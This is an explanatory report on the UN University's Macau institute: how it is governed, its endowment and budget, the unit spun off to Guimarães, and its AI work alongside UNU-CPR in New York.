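# The United Nations University Institute in Macau and its relations with the wider UNU system

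## Who oversees the Macau institute and who pays for it

The United Nations University (UNU) is a research and training body of the United Nations, with headquarters in Tokyo and 13 institutes in 12 countries. Each institute does research and training for governments and other parts of the UN on its own subject, such as water, global health or development economics. UNU has few students. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 366 postgraduates and 220 active projects across the system.

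The institute in Macau, a special administrative region of China, works on digital technology and sustainable development, and much of its current work is on artificial intelligence. UNU founded it in 1991 and opened it in 1992 as the International Institute for Software Technology (UNU-IIST). Founding it required a decision by the UNU Council, the university's governing board, because only the Council can set up an institute. UNU-IIST later became the Institute on Computing and Society (UNU-CS) and is now the UNU Institute in Macau, or UNU Macau. Its mandate widened from software to the effects of computing on society, and then to digital technology as a tool of development.

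UNU Macau still uses its first name alongside the current one. Its home page, which has news from as late as April 2026, shows "International Institute for Software Technology" under the current title. UNU Macau's notice of a February 2026 visit by officials from the Chinese foreign ministry's office in Macau, *The United Nations University International Institute for Software Technology Hosts Delegation* (2026), also uses both names. The older name is probably still in the institute's founding documents.

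### The chain of authority

UNU's Charter, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1973, puts the Council at the top. The UN Secretary-General and the Director-General of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, jointly appoint 12 of the Council's 16 members for six-year terms. The other four seats go by office to the Secretary-General, UNESCO's Director-General, the Executive Director of UNITAR (the UN's institute for training and research) and the Rector, who heads UNU.

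Appointed members of the Council sit as individuals and do not formally represent their countries. This matters for the Macau institute because the Council has included scholars from mainland China. Xin Fang, of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, left in May 2025, and Mu Rongping, a specialist in innovation policy, joined the next day, according to UNU's *Six Distinguished Leaders Appointed to the United Nations University Council* (2025).

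Under the amended Charter text that UNU publishes, the Council decides whether to set up an institute, adopts statutes, approves the work programme, adopts the budget and can issue directives. But it is a part-time board. The Charter requires one regular session a year, and the Council met twice in 2025.

UNU Council's *Report of the Council of the United Nations University* (2025) states that each institute's statute and host country agreement set out its specific mandate. The statute comes from the Council. The Rector concludes the agreement with the host country, with the Council's approval, and one purpose of such agreements is to protect academic freedom. Although the host government is a party to the agreement, the Charter gives it no vote on the Council and no power to appoint the director.

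The Rector is UNU's chief academic and administrative officer, with the rank of UN Under-Secretary-General. The Secretary-General appoints the Rector from three to five candidates the Council has approved, and UNESCO's Director-General must agree. A term normally lasts five years, and a Rector may serve two terms. UNU's latest annual report names Tshilidzi Marwala of South Africa as Rector and describes 2025 as his third year, so a normal first term would run into 2028.

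Most proposals start with the Rector, who drafts the work programme and the budget. A UN committee on administrative and budgetary questions comments on the estimates before the Council votes on them. The Rector then authorises the spending. He may accept gifts on UNU's behalf after consulting the Council's chair. He needs the Council's approval if a gift involves an activity outside the existing programme or could leave UNU with a financial liability.

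The Rector works through UNU Centre, the coordinating part of the university. Its administration sets common standards for finance, staffing and procurement, produces the accounts and deals with the auditors. The Charter also charges UNU Centre with helping the Rector to plan "subjects of research and areas of training" for the whole university. The Charter's articles on the institutes do not reserve any subject for a particular institute. The Rector can therefore place work on AI in Macau, in another institute or in a new one, provided the Council approves the programme and the money.

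Each institute has a director, who runs its budget, research and daily operations. Jingbo Huang has directed the Macau institute since 2018, according to her UNU staff profile, *Jingbo Huang*. Pastorin (2026) quoted her as director in March 2026 in the Macau Post Daily report *UNU Macau continues to foster youth innovation, training*.

The Charter can be read two ways on how independent a director is. Under one article, each institute is "under the authority of a Director", who need only "collaborate" with the Rector. Under another, the Rector appoints the directors, unless an institute's founding agreement provides otherwise, and they are responsible solely to the Rector in their work. In practice directors have considerable freedom. For example, they choose the mix of professional and support posts, and the Rector can delegate further staffing decisions to them. But the post depends much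 more on the Rector than on the host government or local partners.

UNU Macau also has an advisory board. According to UNU Macau's *Advisory Board*, the Rector appoints its members, who serve as individuals and advise on research priorities, growth and international partnerships. UNU Macau (2026) announced the appointment of Caroline Li, a professor of biomedical engineering and data analytics in London, for September 2026 to August 2030. Such boards usually include the Rector and the director too. They help with fundraising and hear about the budget while it is being prepared, but they cannot approve it or overrule the director.

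The director can raise matters with UNU's leadership through the Conference of Directors and, at times, the Management Group. The Conference is an annual meeting of all the institute heads which, under the Charter, reviews research and advises the Rector on new programmes. The Management Group is smaller and meets regularly to assess new initiatives. The Rector chairs it, and the other members are normally the two vice-rectors, the director of administration, the legal adviser, the chief of staff and three institute directors who serve in rotation. UNU Macau's director, like those of most other institutes, therefore has no seat for much of the time. The exception is the director of the environment institute in Bonn, Shen Xiaomeng, who attends as Vice-Rector in Europe.

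### The money

UNU gets nothing from the UN's regular budget. It lives on voluntary contributions and on the returns from an endowment, and each institute has its own mix of the two. In the estimates that UNU (2025) put before the Council for the 2026–2027 biennium, the two-year period for which it plans, UNU Macau has $5.781 million out of $118.3 million, a little under 5 per cent. (The overview of the same document gives the total as $119.3 million; the detailed tables add up to the lower figure.)

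Two other units are useful for comparison. The UNU Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), with offices in New York and Geneva, advises the UN and its member states, including on AI. The Operating Unit on Policy-Driven Electronic Governance (UNU-EGOV), in Guimarães, Portugal, grew out of work that began in Macau. The three are similar in size but have quite different sources of funding. The figures are totals for the two years, in thousands of US dollars.

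| Source of income | UNU Macau | UNU-CPR | UNU-EGOV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Endowment income | 4,316 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Institutional funding, mainly from host governments | 593 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Surplus from earlier years | 413 | 1,731 | 2,027 |
| Project funding | 441 | 1,742 | 0 |
| Cost recovery (overheads charged to projects) | 18 | 168 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5,781** | **6,641** | **4,127** |

Endowment income covers about 75 per cent of UNU Macau's budget, compared with 45 per cent at UNU-CPR, 2 per cent at UNU-EGOV and 30 per cent across UNU as a whole. Only the small biotechnology programme in Caracas gets a larger share of its budget from endowment income. Among the institutes outside UNU Centre, only the development economics institute in Helsinki receives a larger amount.

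UNU Macau has its own endowment and its own line in the accounts. UNU-CPR's $3 million is different because UNU-CPR belongs to UNU Centre, and its endowment income is part of UNU Centre's. UNU-EGOV's accounts also fell under UNU Centre until this biennium, when UNU began to budget for it as a separate unit.

UNU's estimates count only confirmed funding, so the final figures are usually higher. Its estimate for 2024–2025 began at $113.6 million and had reached $127.5 million by the annual report for 2025. The gap is widest for units that raise money project by project. UNU-CPR received $11.1 million for projects in 2022–2023, and the $1.7 million now in its budget is a minimum. The difference in size between UNU-CPR in New York and the Macau institute may well be larger than the table shows.

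Donors, mostly host governments in UNU's early decades, gave the endowment's capital, and the UN Secretary-General is responsible for investing it in a single UNU Endowment Fund. Each endowed unit receives a share of the returns that broadly follows its share of the capital. In 1999 the Council limited withdrawals to 5 per cent a year of the fund's average market value over five years. UNU has used a lower rate of 4.5 per cent for the last two budgets.

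From these figures one can estimate how much capital stands behind UNU Macau. The institute expects $4.316 million over two years, or $2.158 million a year. If that is 4.5 per cent of the capital, then

$2.158 million ÷ 0.045 ≈ $48 million.

This is an estimate of a five-year average, not a published balance. The method is rough, at least for smaller sums, because it gives UNU-EGOV about $1.1 million, while UNU puts its smallest endowments at $5 million. It gives about $400 million for the whole fund, of which Macau's share would be about 12 per cent.

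The five-year average steadies the income. If the fund held its value for four years and then lost a fifth of it in the next, the average and the payment would fall by only 4 per cent. If the fund stayed at that lower value, the payment would eventually fall by the full fifth.

With an endowment of this size, the institute depends little on its host's yearly decisions. Institutional funding, which at UNU comes mainly through host country agreements, makes up about a tenth of UNU Macau's budget. The government of Macau contributed $265,165 to UNU in 2025, and the list of contributors has no separate entry for mainland China. UNU-EGOV, in Guimarães, depends on institutional funding for almost half of its budget, and its host, Portugal, gave UNU $1,459,944 in the same year. If Portugal withdrew its funding, UNU-EGOV would be in trouble within months, while UNU Macau could lose its whole host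 grant and continue with some cuts.

The reserves differ in the same way. UNU expected UNU Macau to end 2025 with an uncommitted surplus of $3.642 million and plans to use $413,000 of it in the new budget. UNU-EGOV expected $2.035 million and plans to use all but $8,000. UNU-CPR would keep $79,000. In 2022–2023, UNU Macau's endowment income of $4.062 million exceeded its total spending.

UNU's leadership regards institutes without endowments as fragile because they must follow donors' preferences. The Council has therefore urged caution about creating new institutes unless the host provides substantial capital. By this standard, UNU Macau is in principle one of the more secure parts of the university.

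The institute is financially secure but does not have a large research budget. Of the $5.781 million, $3.761 million goes to staff and other personnel and $1.479 million to general expenses. Academic programmes receive $100,000 of core money over two years, of which $80,000 is for small internal grants, meant partly to help staff win outside funding, and $20,000 is for innovation. The number of funded staff posts falls from eight to seven. Salaries also cover researchers' time, so the $100,000 understates the research effort, but work that needs much more than staff time depends on outside clients. The largest such project is a $176,000 AI simulator of social and economic policies for the Arab region, in partnership with a UN regional commission. A study of AI as a public good, for the Asian Development Bank, brings in $23,000. The institute can survive on this budget without many commissions,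 but it can hardly start a large AI programme alone.

The Council also controls the endowment income. It sets the ceiling on withdrawals, adopts the budget that includes this income and must authorise any use of the surplus. UNU Macau cannot spend the capital. If the Council allowed the full 5 per cent, the institute would gain roughly $480,000 over two years, based on the estimate above.

The Rector's power over the money is narrower. The draft authorisation for 2026–2027 lets him move up to 15 per cent from UNU Centre to the institutes, and up to 15 per cent from any budget line within an institute. It does not let him move money from one institute to another, so he could not simply use Macau's endowment income to build up AI work elsewhere. New institutes, such as the one planned for AI in Bologna, need their own funding.

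### The UN80 reform

All of this could change with the UN80 Initiative, the Secretary-General's programme to cut duplication across the UN system, which began in March 2025. UNU and UNITAR lead the training and research cluster, one of the initiative's seven. UNITAR's Executive Director reported that she and the UNU Rector had overseen an assessment of how the UN delivers learning and research, along with options for reorganising it. UNU left any effects of the reform out of its 2026–2027 estimates because the work was still under way.

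Global Issues' *UN unveils bold overhaul of strained humanitarian system* (2026) described the plan as it stood by February 2026. UNITAR would absorb the UN System Staff College (UNSSC), which trains UN personnel, to form a single training body, and UNU would absorb the UN Research Institute for Social Development (UNRISD). According to UNSSC, UNITAR and UNU both briefed member states on the proposals.

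On 3 September 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the training merger and established the UN Institute for Capability and Learning Innovation (UNICLI), with a target date of 1 January 2027, as UNSSC (2026) announced. The announcement does not mention UNRISD. If UNRISD joins UNU, the Council will oversee another research body with its own mandate and funding, but the proposal does not by itself change UNU Macau's endowment or its place under the Rector.

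The training merger affects UNU's own board because the Charter reserves a Council seat for the Executive Director of UNITAR, which is about to become part of UNICLI. The seat will presumably pass to the head of the new institute, though an amendment to the Charter would have to go through the General Assembly.

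## The electronic governance unit that moved from Macau to Guimarães

UNU-EGOV began as a programme of the Macau institute. It studies electronic governance, or how governments use digital technology to provide services, make policy and deal with citizens. UNU now mostly calls this digital governance. In 2014 the university created a separate unit in Guimarães, in northern Portugal, and three researchers from Macau moved there to start it.

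### Electronic governance in Macau

Electronic governance was close to the institute's original purpose. In a message for the institute's 30th anniversary (UNU Macau, 2024), the Rector traced its founding to two studies from 1987 to 1989, which found that an institute for computing in developing countries could help the UN and its member states.

UNU-IIST's work on electronic government began in Macau, its host. From 2004 to 2006 the institute contributed to eMacao, a joint project to lay the foundations for electronic government there, and a longer programme of the same name followed. In 2007 the institute set up a Center for Electronic Governance to build on this experience. The centre helped governments in developing countries plan their use of technology, trained officials and developed software. It had projects on national strategy in Afghanistan and Cameroon, and it evaluated an EU–China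 project's training in electronic government. In 2010 the centre became an official programme of UNU-IIST.

The centre also started a conference series for researchers and officials, the International Conference on Theory and Practice of Electronic Governance (ICEGOV). The first took place in Macau in 2007, and the next three in Cairo, Bogotá and Beijing.

### The move

The UNU Council approved the new unit, UNU-EGOV, and adopted its statute in Rome on 12 May 2014. Rector David Malone signed two agreements with Portugal in Lisbon on 23 May, and the unit started work on 1 July. UNU-EGOV lists a first team of five. Tomasz Janowski, Elsa Estevez and Sara Fernandes came from the Macau programme, and two locally recruited administrators joined them in late August.

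Portugal's parliament, the Assembleia da República (2015), approved the agreement on the unit's creation, operation and location only the following year. The last article of the statute had allowed for an early start by letting the Rector take financial and other steps to begin operations under the Council's authority.

Neither the statute nor UNU-EGOV's account of its own origins gives a reason for leaving Macau, and the statute does not mention Macau. UNU-EGOV writes that it "builds upon a decade of Electronic Governance work" there. It also says that the Portuguese state agreed to operating and capital contributions, and that the University of Minho (UMinho) agreed to supply premises, personnel and infrastructure and signed its own agreement with UNU in October 2014. This support explains how the unit could open in Guimarães, but it does not show that Macau had refused similar support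 or that UNU was dissatisfied with the Macau institute.

### What an operating unit is

The host country agreement, which the Assembleia da República (2015) also approved, does little to clarify the term "Operating Unit", which it defines as an operating unit of the university in Guimarães.

In UNU's *Statute of the United Nations University Operating Unit on Policy-Driven Electronic Governance* (2014), the Council establishes UNU-EGOV as "a research and training programme of the University". Under its published statute, UNU's institute in Tokyo is a "research and training centre". The Council can create both types of unit, and both are part of the university.

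UNU-EGOV resembles an institute in many ways. It can sign contracts, own property and bring legal proceedings with the Rector's approval. It has academic freedom in its choice of subjects and methods. UNU must keep the unit's money in a special account and use it only for the unit's purposes. Only the Council can dissolve the unit, on the grounds that it has done its job or can no longer function effectively.

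The unit's leadership is a little different. The Rector appoints its Head, normally for four years, with one possible renewal of up to four more. The unit also has an Advisory Committee made up of the Rector, the Head and up to three appointed members, one of them from Portugal. Under the statute, this committee adopts the budget before the Council considers it, which is a stronger role than UNU's advisory boards generally have, at least on paper.

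The unit's lower standing was clearest when its budget was still part of UNU Centre's. UNU says it separated the two budgets to underline the unit's "independent operational mandate" and to make its spending and results more transparent.

Before building work planned for 2018, UMinho reported that UNU-EGOV's main goal was to become a UNU institute by the end of 2019, with help from the university and the municipality of Guimarães. It is still an operating unit, but the UNU Council counts it among UNU's 13 institutes in its reports to the UN, so the distinction has largely disappeared outside the legal documents.

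### Macau after the move

The Macau institute lost three researchers and a conference series, which would be a heavy loss today, when it has seven funded staff posts. It also lost its position as UNU's main centre for electronic governance. UNU-EGOV's *Opening Ceremony Leaflet* introduced the new unit as the UNU body dedicated to research and teaching in the field. Macau could still work on digital government, but the unit in Portugal was now the obvious place for governments to seek UNU's advice on it.

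ICEGOV has continued under UNU-EGOV. The 2024 conference, in South Africa, drew 330 participants from 49 countries, according to the UNU Council, and its subjects included AI for inclusion. UNU-EGOV chose Abuja, Nigeria, for the 2025 conference and Riyadh for 2026.

In 2015 UNU turned the Macau institute into the Institute on Computing and Society. Its new director, Michael Best, came from the Georgia Institute of Technology to build it "from scratch". He planned three laboratories, which would work on technology for peacebuilding, women's empowerment, and data that local communities could collect and trust. None was mainly about public administration, so the new institute did not replace the electronic governance unit that had moved to Portugal. The change came within a year or so of the move, but the timing alone does not show that one led to the other.

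UNU Macau has since moved back towards serving governments. It wants to be a "go-to think tank" on digital technology for the UN system and its member states. Under its statute, UNU-EGOV is meant to help the same clients use digital technology to govern better. UNU Macau also lists training and international meetings among its main activities, and UNU-EGOV also holds both.

### The two programmes in 2026–2027

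UNU has budgeted similar amounts for the two units' academic programmes. The figures below cover two years and exclude most staff costs.

| Programme | Thousands of US dollars |
|---|---:|
| **UNU Macau** | **493** |
| AI simulator of economic and social policies | 176 |
| Education and training | 102 |
| Seed grants for research and training | 80 |
| Women, peace and cybersecurity in Asia and the Pacific | 62 |
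| Digitalisation and human development | 30 |
| AI as a public good | 23 |
| Innovation fund | 20 |
| **UNU-EGOV** | **437** |
| Community building and institutional development | 309 |
| Research on digital transformation and governance | 128 |

(A summary table later in the same document attaches some of Macau's figures to the wrong projects. The figures here come from the detailed programme pages.)

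On a broader measure, each unit's share of UNU's spending on academic activities, UNU-EGOV is slightly ahead, with 5.3 per cent to Macau's 4.8.

Most of Macau's money is for separate projects, several of them short. The study of AI as a public good was due to end in January 2026 and the cybersecurity research in June, while the simulator runs until March 2028. UNU-EGOV, by contrast, has two continuing programmes. The larger funds ICEGOV, fellowships, teaching and work with universities in developing countries. The smaller covers research on digital strategy and regulation, new technologies in government, public participation, and the use of digital policy to address global problems.

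The clients also differ, as the Macau institute works largely for international organisations. These include the Asian Development Bank, the UN commission for the Arab region, and UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, with which it has worked on gender and AI since the pandemic. It also contributes to World Bank work on AI and the digital economy, and advises the government of Macau on diversifying the economy.

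UNU-EGOV works more directly with national governments. It has designed training for Egypt, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Cabo Verde, and it hosts civil servants on three-month fellowships. Each year it aims to produce six policy publications and receive two requests for advice from member states. The UNU Council reported that the unit's main initiative in 2024 was a forum on digital governance for southern and eastern Africa, with representatives of 18 countries. The unit also assessed local governments' online services and launched an index for rating hospital websites.

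About two-fifths of Macau's programme money goes to the two projects explicitly about AI. UNU-EGOV has no separate budget line for AI, but it addresses AI in its research on new technologies in government and its contributions to UN discussions on AI governance. It also contributes to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among UN member states on digital cooperation.

The Macau institute and UNU-EGOV overlap most clearly in their work with public officials. The institute plans AI training for policymakers and diplomats, while UNU-EGOV plans executive and online courses on digital governance for much the same people. Both list the UN commission for the Arab region and the UN's economic and social affairs department as partners. Their degree plans are also similar. UNU-EGOV plans a joint doctorate in digital governance with UMinho and the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg,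 and the Macau institute may start a double master's degree in global AI governance with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

There is still a reasonable division of labour. Macau builds an AI system for policymaking and studies AI as a technology, while UNU-EGOV studies the administrations that have to use such systems. UNU's own categories roughly match this division. Most of Macau's projects come under "transformative technologies", and both of UNU-EGOV's programmes come under economic and social development. However, the simulator, Macau's largest AI project, also comes under economic and social development.

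### Working together

UNU-EGOV expects to work more closely with Macau in 2026–2027. According to UNU's budget document, it will help organise the UNU AI Conference and assist with the activities of the AI network, which UNU launched at Macau's conference in 2024. "More closely" suggests that the two already cooperate to some extent, but neither unit's programme describes a finished joint project, and the section on Macau does not mention UNU-EGOV.

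UNU-EGOV also has its own plans for bringing the institutes together. It will edit a book on digital governance and sustainable development, with chapters by researchers from across UNU, and hold a workshop at ICEGOV that several institutes will help organise. It wants to encourage the creation of a UNU Digital Governance Network.

This network would be separate from the one on AI, but their subjects overlap. UNU-EGOV's own programme includes AI governance, and a researcher who studies AI in public services could reasonably join either network. UNU does not explain how the two would relate. The plan could draw some AI work to Guimarães, but that is only an inference, and UNU-EGOV's offer to help with the AI network suggests cooperation. The digital governance network could also cover many subjects that have little to do with AI, such as open data, digital identity and online public services.

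The best evidence of past cooperation is Kaleidoscope, a research programme supported by UNU's Vice-Rector in Europe. UNU-EGOV and six other institutes took part, but Macau did not. Distance may have been a factor, since the programme was run from Bonn, although the institute for natural resources in Africa did take part.

The budget document also has a table showing which other UNU units each unit collaborates with. UNU Macau lists seven partners: UNU-EGOV, UNU-CPR, and the institutes for environment and human security, sustainability, global health, innovation, and development economics. Only UNU-CPR and UNU-CRIS, the institute in Bruges that studies regional cooperation, list Macau, under its old name, UNU-CS. Five units list UNU-EGOV.

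The table is too unreliable to show that Macau claims many partners who do not think of it as one. UNU-EGOV's row has marks for the global health institute, the Vice-Rectorate in Bonn and UNU-EGOV itself, but none for Macau, UNU-CPR or UNU-CRIS, although UNU-EGOV's written plans name all three as partners. The Dresden institute is also marked as its own partner. A similar table of outside partners omits Macau's work with the World Bank, which the text describes.

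A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that two units do not work together. Marks on both sides are somewhat better evidence that they do, and Macau has these only with UNU-CPR.

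## The New York centre and advice to the UN on AI

The UNU Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR) in New York is the part of UNU most involved in advising the UN on how to govern AI. Its staff write for diplomats and UN officials, mostly on peace and security, development finance and the reform of international institutions.

UNU-CPR belongs to UNU Centre, but UNU also counts it among the 13 institutes, and the UNU Council left it out when it listed UNU Centre's parts in March 2025. UNU-CPR does some work for the whole university. It represents UNU on the High-Level Committee on Programmes, where UN organisations coordinate their policies, and prepares UNU's part in meetings of the UN's agency heads. In May 2024 the committee issued a white paper on AI governance, which the United Nations also treated as a contribution to the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

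UNU-CPR's offices in New York and Geneva make this work easier because its researchers can meet delegates during a negotiation and brief them in person. The General Assembly and the Secretary-General are in New York, while the UN's human rights office and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are in Geneva. The Macau institute, by contrast, is the only UN body in its region.

### A small programme

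UNU-CPR's AI work belongs to its Anticipatory Action and Innovation programme, which began in early 2023 under Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a data scientist. United Nations University's *UNU-CPR Strengthens its Foresight Capacity with Hiring of Senior Data Scientist* lists the programme's priorities as humanitarian response, peace and disarmament, health, and climate change. AI was only one of the programme's subjects, but by the end of 2023 many of its publications were about AI ethics and governance.

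UNU has budgeted $222,000 and three personnel for the programme for 2026–2027. This is the smallest budget of UNU-CPR's three programmes, behind equitable development ($1.049 million) and conflict prevention ($471,000), and about 3 per cent of the centre's total. The programme also covers work unrelated to AI, such as support for a UN envoy on future generations. New grants could increase its budget, as with the rest of UNU-CPR's project funding.

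The Macau institute's two projects explicitly about AI have $199,000 between them. UNU-CPR doesn't have much money for AI either, and its main advantage is its access to the people who make UN policy.

### The High-level Advisory Body on AI

Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023 to recommend how countries could govern AI together. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity.

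UNU-CPR was working on AI governance before the UN's new advisory body on AI met. On 17 October, Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023) published a technical note on the main questions in global AI governance. Fournier-Tombs also became the body's Research Lead. According to United Nations University's *Senior UNU-CPR Data Scientist Appointed Research Lead for New UN Advisory Body*, she was to coordinate research for the body's members on AI's risks and opportunities and on ways to govern it.

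The United Nations' project document, *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), points to a more limited role for UNU-CPR in the body than the "central" one the UNU Council later described. The Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had the leading role. His office hosted the secretariat, ran the project team and cleared its communications. UNU was one of two partner organisations and shared responsibility with Gill's office for impartial analysis that could help members agree on disputed questions.

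UNU asked for none of the project's $357,581, so it presumably covered its own costs. Almost three-quarters of the money was for bringing the members to a meeting in New York in December 2023.

The partners also expected members of the project team to work from the Envoy's premises in the UN Secretariat building in New York every week, during core hours, barring exceptional circumstances. This was practical for someone at UNU-CPR, but a researcher from the Macau institute would have had to move.

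The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, just before the Summit of the Future in New York. It proposed an international scientific panel on AI, a policy dialogue between governments, an AI standards exchange, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. At the summit, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact. The body's recommendations "provided inspiration" for the member states, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025).

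UNU-CPR also promoted the recommendations of an earlier group, the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, and the UNU Council credits this work with influencing the Compact. The Council was reporting on its own university's achievements, so its claim calls for some caution. It is hard to say how much this work, or UNU-EGOV's contribution, changed the text.

### The Scientific Advisory Board

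UNU-CPR's other advisory role covers science as a whole. The Secretary-General created his Scientific Advisory Board in August 2023 to keep UN leaders informed about new research and technology. It has eight outside scientists and seven members from the UN system. One of the seven is the UNU Rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, according to United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board*.

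UNU's budget document calls UNU-CPR the board's "secretariat and research lead". The board's report for 2025, the United Nations' *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), describes a slightly different division of labour, in which the Secretary-General's executive office leads the programme and briefs senior officials, while UNU reviews the evidence and drafts the board's briefs. United Nations University's *Supporting the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board* (2025) also describes UNU-CPR's "primary role" as research and briefs. "Research lead" therefore seems the safer description.

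UNU drafted nine briefs in 2025, three more than planned. Only one was about AI, and it covered how outsiders can check what the most advanced ("frontier") systems do and whether developers' claims about them are true. The others ranged from deep-sea mining to small nuclear reactors. A brief on AI deception had also been started by the board. The board sends its briefs to the UN's Resident Coordinators, who lead UN teams in individual countries.

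The board also surveys new developments in science every year. For the United Nations' *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), it gathered views from 192 scientists and technologists and named AI first among the advances that affect the UN's work. UNU ran the consultations for the survey in 2025 and helped write it.

More money is available for the board than UNU-CPR's own programme budget shows. The joint programme that supports it has an approved budget of $2.14 million and now runs until the end of 2027. Its donors include the Italian foundation Compagnia di San Paolo ($1 million) and Quebec's research fund ($200,000). UNU shares the programme with the Secretary-General's office and the UN's project services agency, and it is unclear how much of the budget is UNU's.

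### Macau's paper for the Summit of the Future

The Macau institute approached the 2024 summit from outside the advisory bodies. On 17 July it published a paper based on discussions at its AI conference in April, as UNU's contribution to the summit. Hidalgo-Sanchis (2024), in *The UNU Macau AI Conference 2024*, set out three policy directions:

- **Training:** organisations should adapt AI training to conditions in developing countries, focus it on practical results and help experts in different sectors to learn from one another.
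- **Foresight:** researchers should look ahead to find where AI will require new policies, with particular attention to local needs in the Global South.
- **Cooperation:** the new UNU Global AI Network should connect organisations and promote policymaking based on evidence, including the views of the Global South and the "cultural East".

These are broad aims, and the third is partly an argument for supporting UNU's own network. They would have been hard to turn into text for the Compact, especially in July, when the Advisory Body had been at work for almost nine months and the summit was only two months away.

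There is little sign that anyone used the paper. The online library of the UN Innovation Network, which connects staff across the UN system, has an entry for it, *The UNU Macau AI Conference 2024*. The entry shows that the paper circulated a little, but it is not evidence that a negotiator read it.

The Advisory Body later proposed a training network that resembles the first of the Macau institute's policy directions. But it already had a working group on development and digital divides in November 2023, five months before the Macau conference, so the resemblance more likely comes from a shared concern than from the paper's influence.

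### Joint work and shared researchers

The clearest product of cooperation between the two institutes is UNU's guidance on synthetic data, which a computer program generates to imitate some statistical properties of real data. Developers use it to train AI when real data is scarce, biased or private. For example, a hospital could train a model on artificial patient records without exposing the real ones.

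Marwala in Tokyo, Fournier-Tombs at UNU-CPR and Stinckwich in Macau first examined the subject in a short policy brief, *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (2023). Five academics from universities in Britain, the Netherlands, Brazil, China and Australia joined them for the full guidelines. Macau's director, Jingbo Huang, provided secretariat support.

In *Recommendations on the Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models*, De Wilde, Arora and colleagues (2024) warned that any model trained on synthetic data can inherit biases from the original data. Synthetic data can also reveal information about real people if the program that generates it follows the original data too closely.

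Seven of their 13 recommendations are technical. For instance, the group advises developers to document how they made the data, add a watermark and test the finished model on real data. The other six are about policy and include global quality standards for local authorities to enforce. The group presented its advice as a complement to the Advisory Body's interim report, and UNU launched the advice at the Macau conference, according to United Nations University's *UNU Macau AI Conference 2024*. In this case, Macau's researchers and UNU-CPR both contributed to the same debate.

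The institutes have also shared staff. Fournier-Tombs, who built up UNU-CPR's AI programme, previously worked at UNU Macau, where she led its research on AI and gender in Southeast Asia. *Gender-Sensitive AI Policy in Southeast Asia*, by Fournier-Tombs, Lee and colleagues, is a report to ITU's regional office on a project with Australian government funding.

Serge Stinckwich, the third author of the 2023 brief, was Macau's head of research from March 2020 to March 2026. He now works at the UNU Paris Office, part of UNU Centre, according to United Nations University's *Serge Stinckwich*. He is leading a report on AI as a digital public good with the Asian Development Bank and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Macau's recent project for the bank was on much the same subject, so he may have taken some of that work with him. Losing a head of research matters to so small an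 institute.

Neither institute's programme for 2026–2027 describes a joint project with the other.

### The new UN bodies on AI

Member states have since created two of the bodies the Advisory Body proposed, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report shortly before the first Global Dialogue, scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva.

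Neither UNU institute can have a seat on the panel, because panel members serve in a personal capacity and independently of any organisation, including the UN, as Guterres told them in remarks the UN published. An institute could still help the secretariat, which Gill coordinates, or take part in the Global Dialogue.

It is unclear whether either institute does so. UNU's plans for 2026–2027 mention UNU-CPR's part in discussions on the global governance of AI, but the plans for the two institutes do not name the panel or the Global Dialogue. UNU wrote them in 2025, before the panel had produced anything, so the omission means little. UNU-CPR has an office in Geneva, a host city of the Global Dialogue.

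### Why New York

One could conclude that UNU passed over the Macau institute. In 2023 that institute already specialised in digital technology and did its own research on AI, yet the Advisory Body's Research Lead came from the New York centre. As with electronic governance, a researcher who had worked on AI in Macau became prominent in the field elsewhere.

The New York centre's location and mandate better explain its role with the Advisory Body. The work required regular attendance in New York, and UNU-CPR exists to advise the UN on policy. The centre also hired Fournier-Tombs months before Guterres announced the body in August 2023, so it can hardly have hired her to keep that role from Macau. UNU did not seem reluctant to be associated with AI work in Macau either, since it presented the Macau institute's conference as the whole university's contribution to the summit.

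Location explains less about the work for the Scientific Advisory Board, because UNU's researchers could review scientific papers and consult experts from almost anywhere. Most of the board's briefs are unrelated to digital technology, so a general policy centre is a natural place to write them. The exception is the brief on frontier AI, for which Macau's computer scientists would have been obvious people to ask. The board's annual report credits the drafting to UNU as a whole and does not name the institutes involved, so the Macau scientists may have helped with it.

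## AI initiatives across the university

UNU Macau plays a larger part in AI work done in the name of the whole university than in advising the UN. It organises a yearly AI conference, runs the UNU Global AI Network and has helped set up joint centres with Chinese universities. UNU is also preparing a new AI institute in Bologna, Italy, and Italy's promised funding for it would exceed UNU Macau's current budget.

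### The Macau conferences

The conferences grew out of earlier meetings on digital technology. According to United Nations University's *UNU Macau AI Conferences*, the institute held a summit in 2021 on technology and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and a data meeting in April 2023. The first AI conference took place on 25 April 2024 and drew nearly 500 people. United Nations University counted 30 technology ministers and senior officials from 20 countries among them.

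That conference launched the network and the guidelines on synthetic data. *UNU Macau AI Conference 2024, AI for All* (Hidalgo-Sanchis, Meng and Nyamawe, 2024) also reported a commitment of seed funding for the network's first project.

The second conference, on 24 October 2025, had over 500 participants and more than 150 speakers. UNU Macau chose its 30 sessions from nearly 300 submissions. For 2026 it received 340 proposals and had room for 16 sessions.

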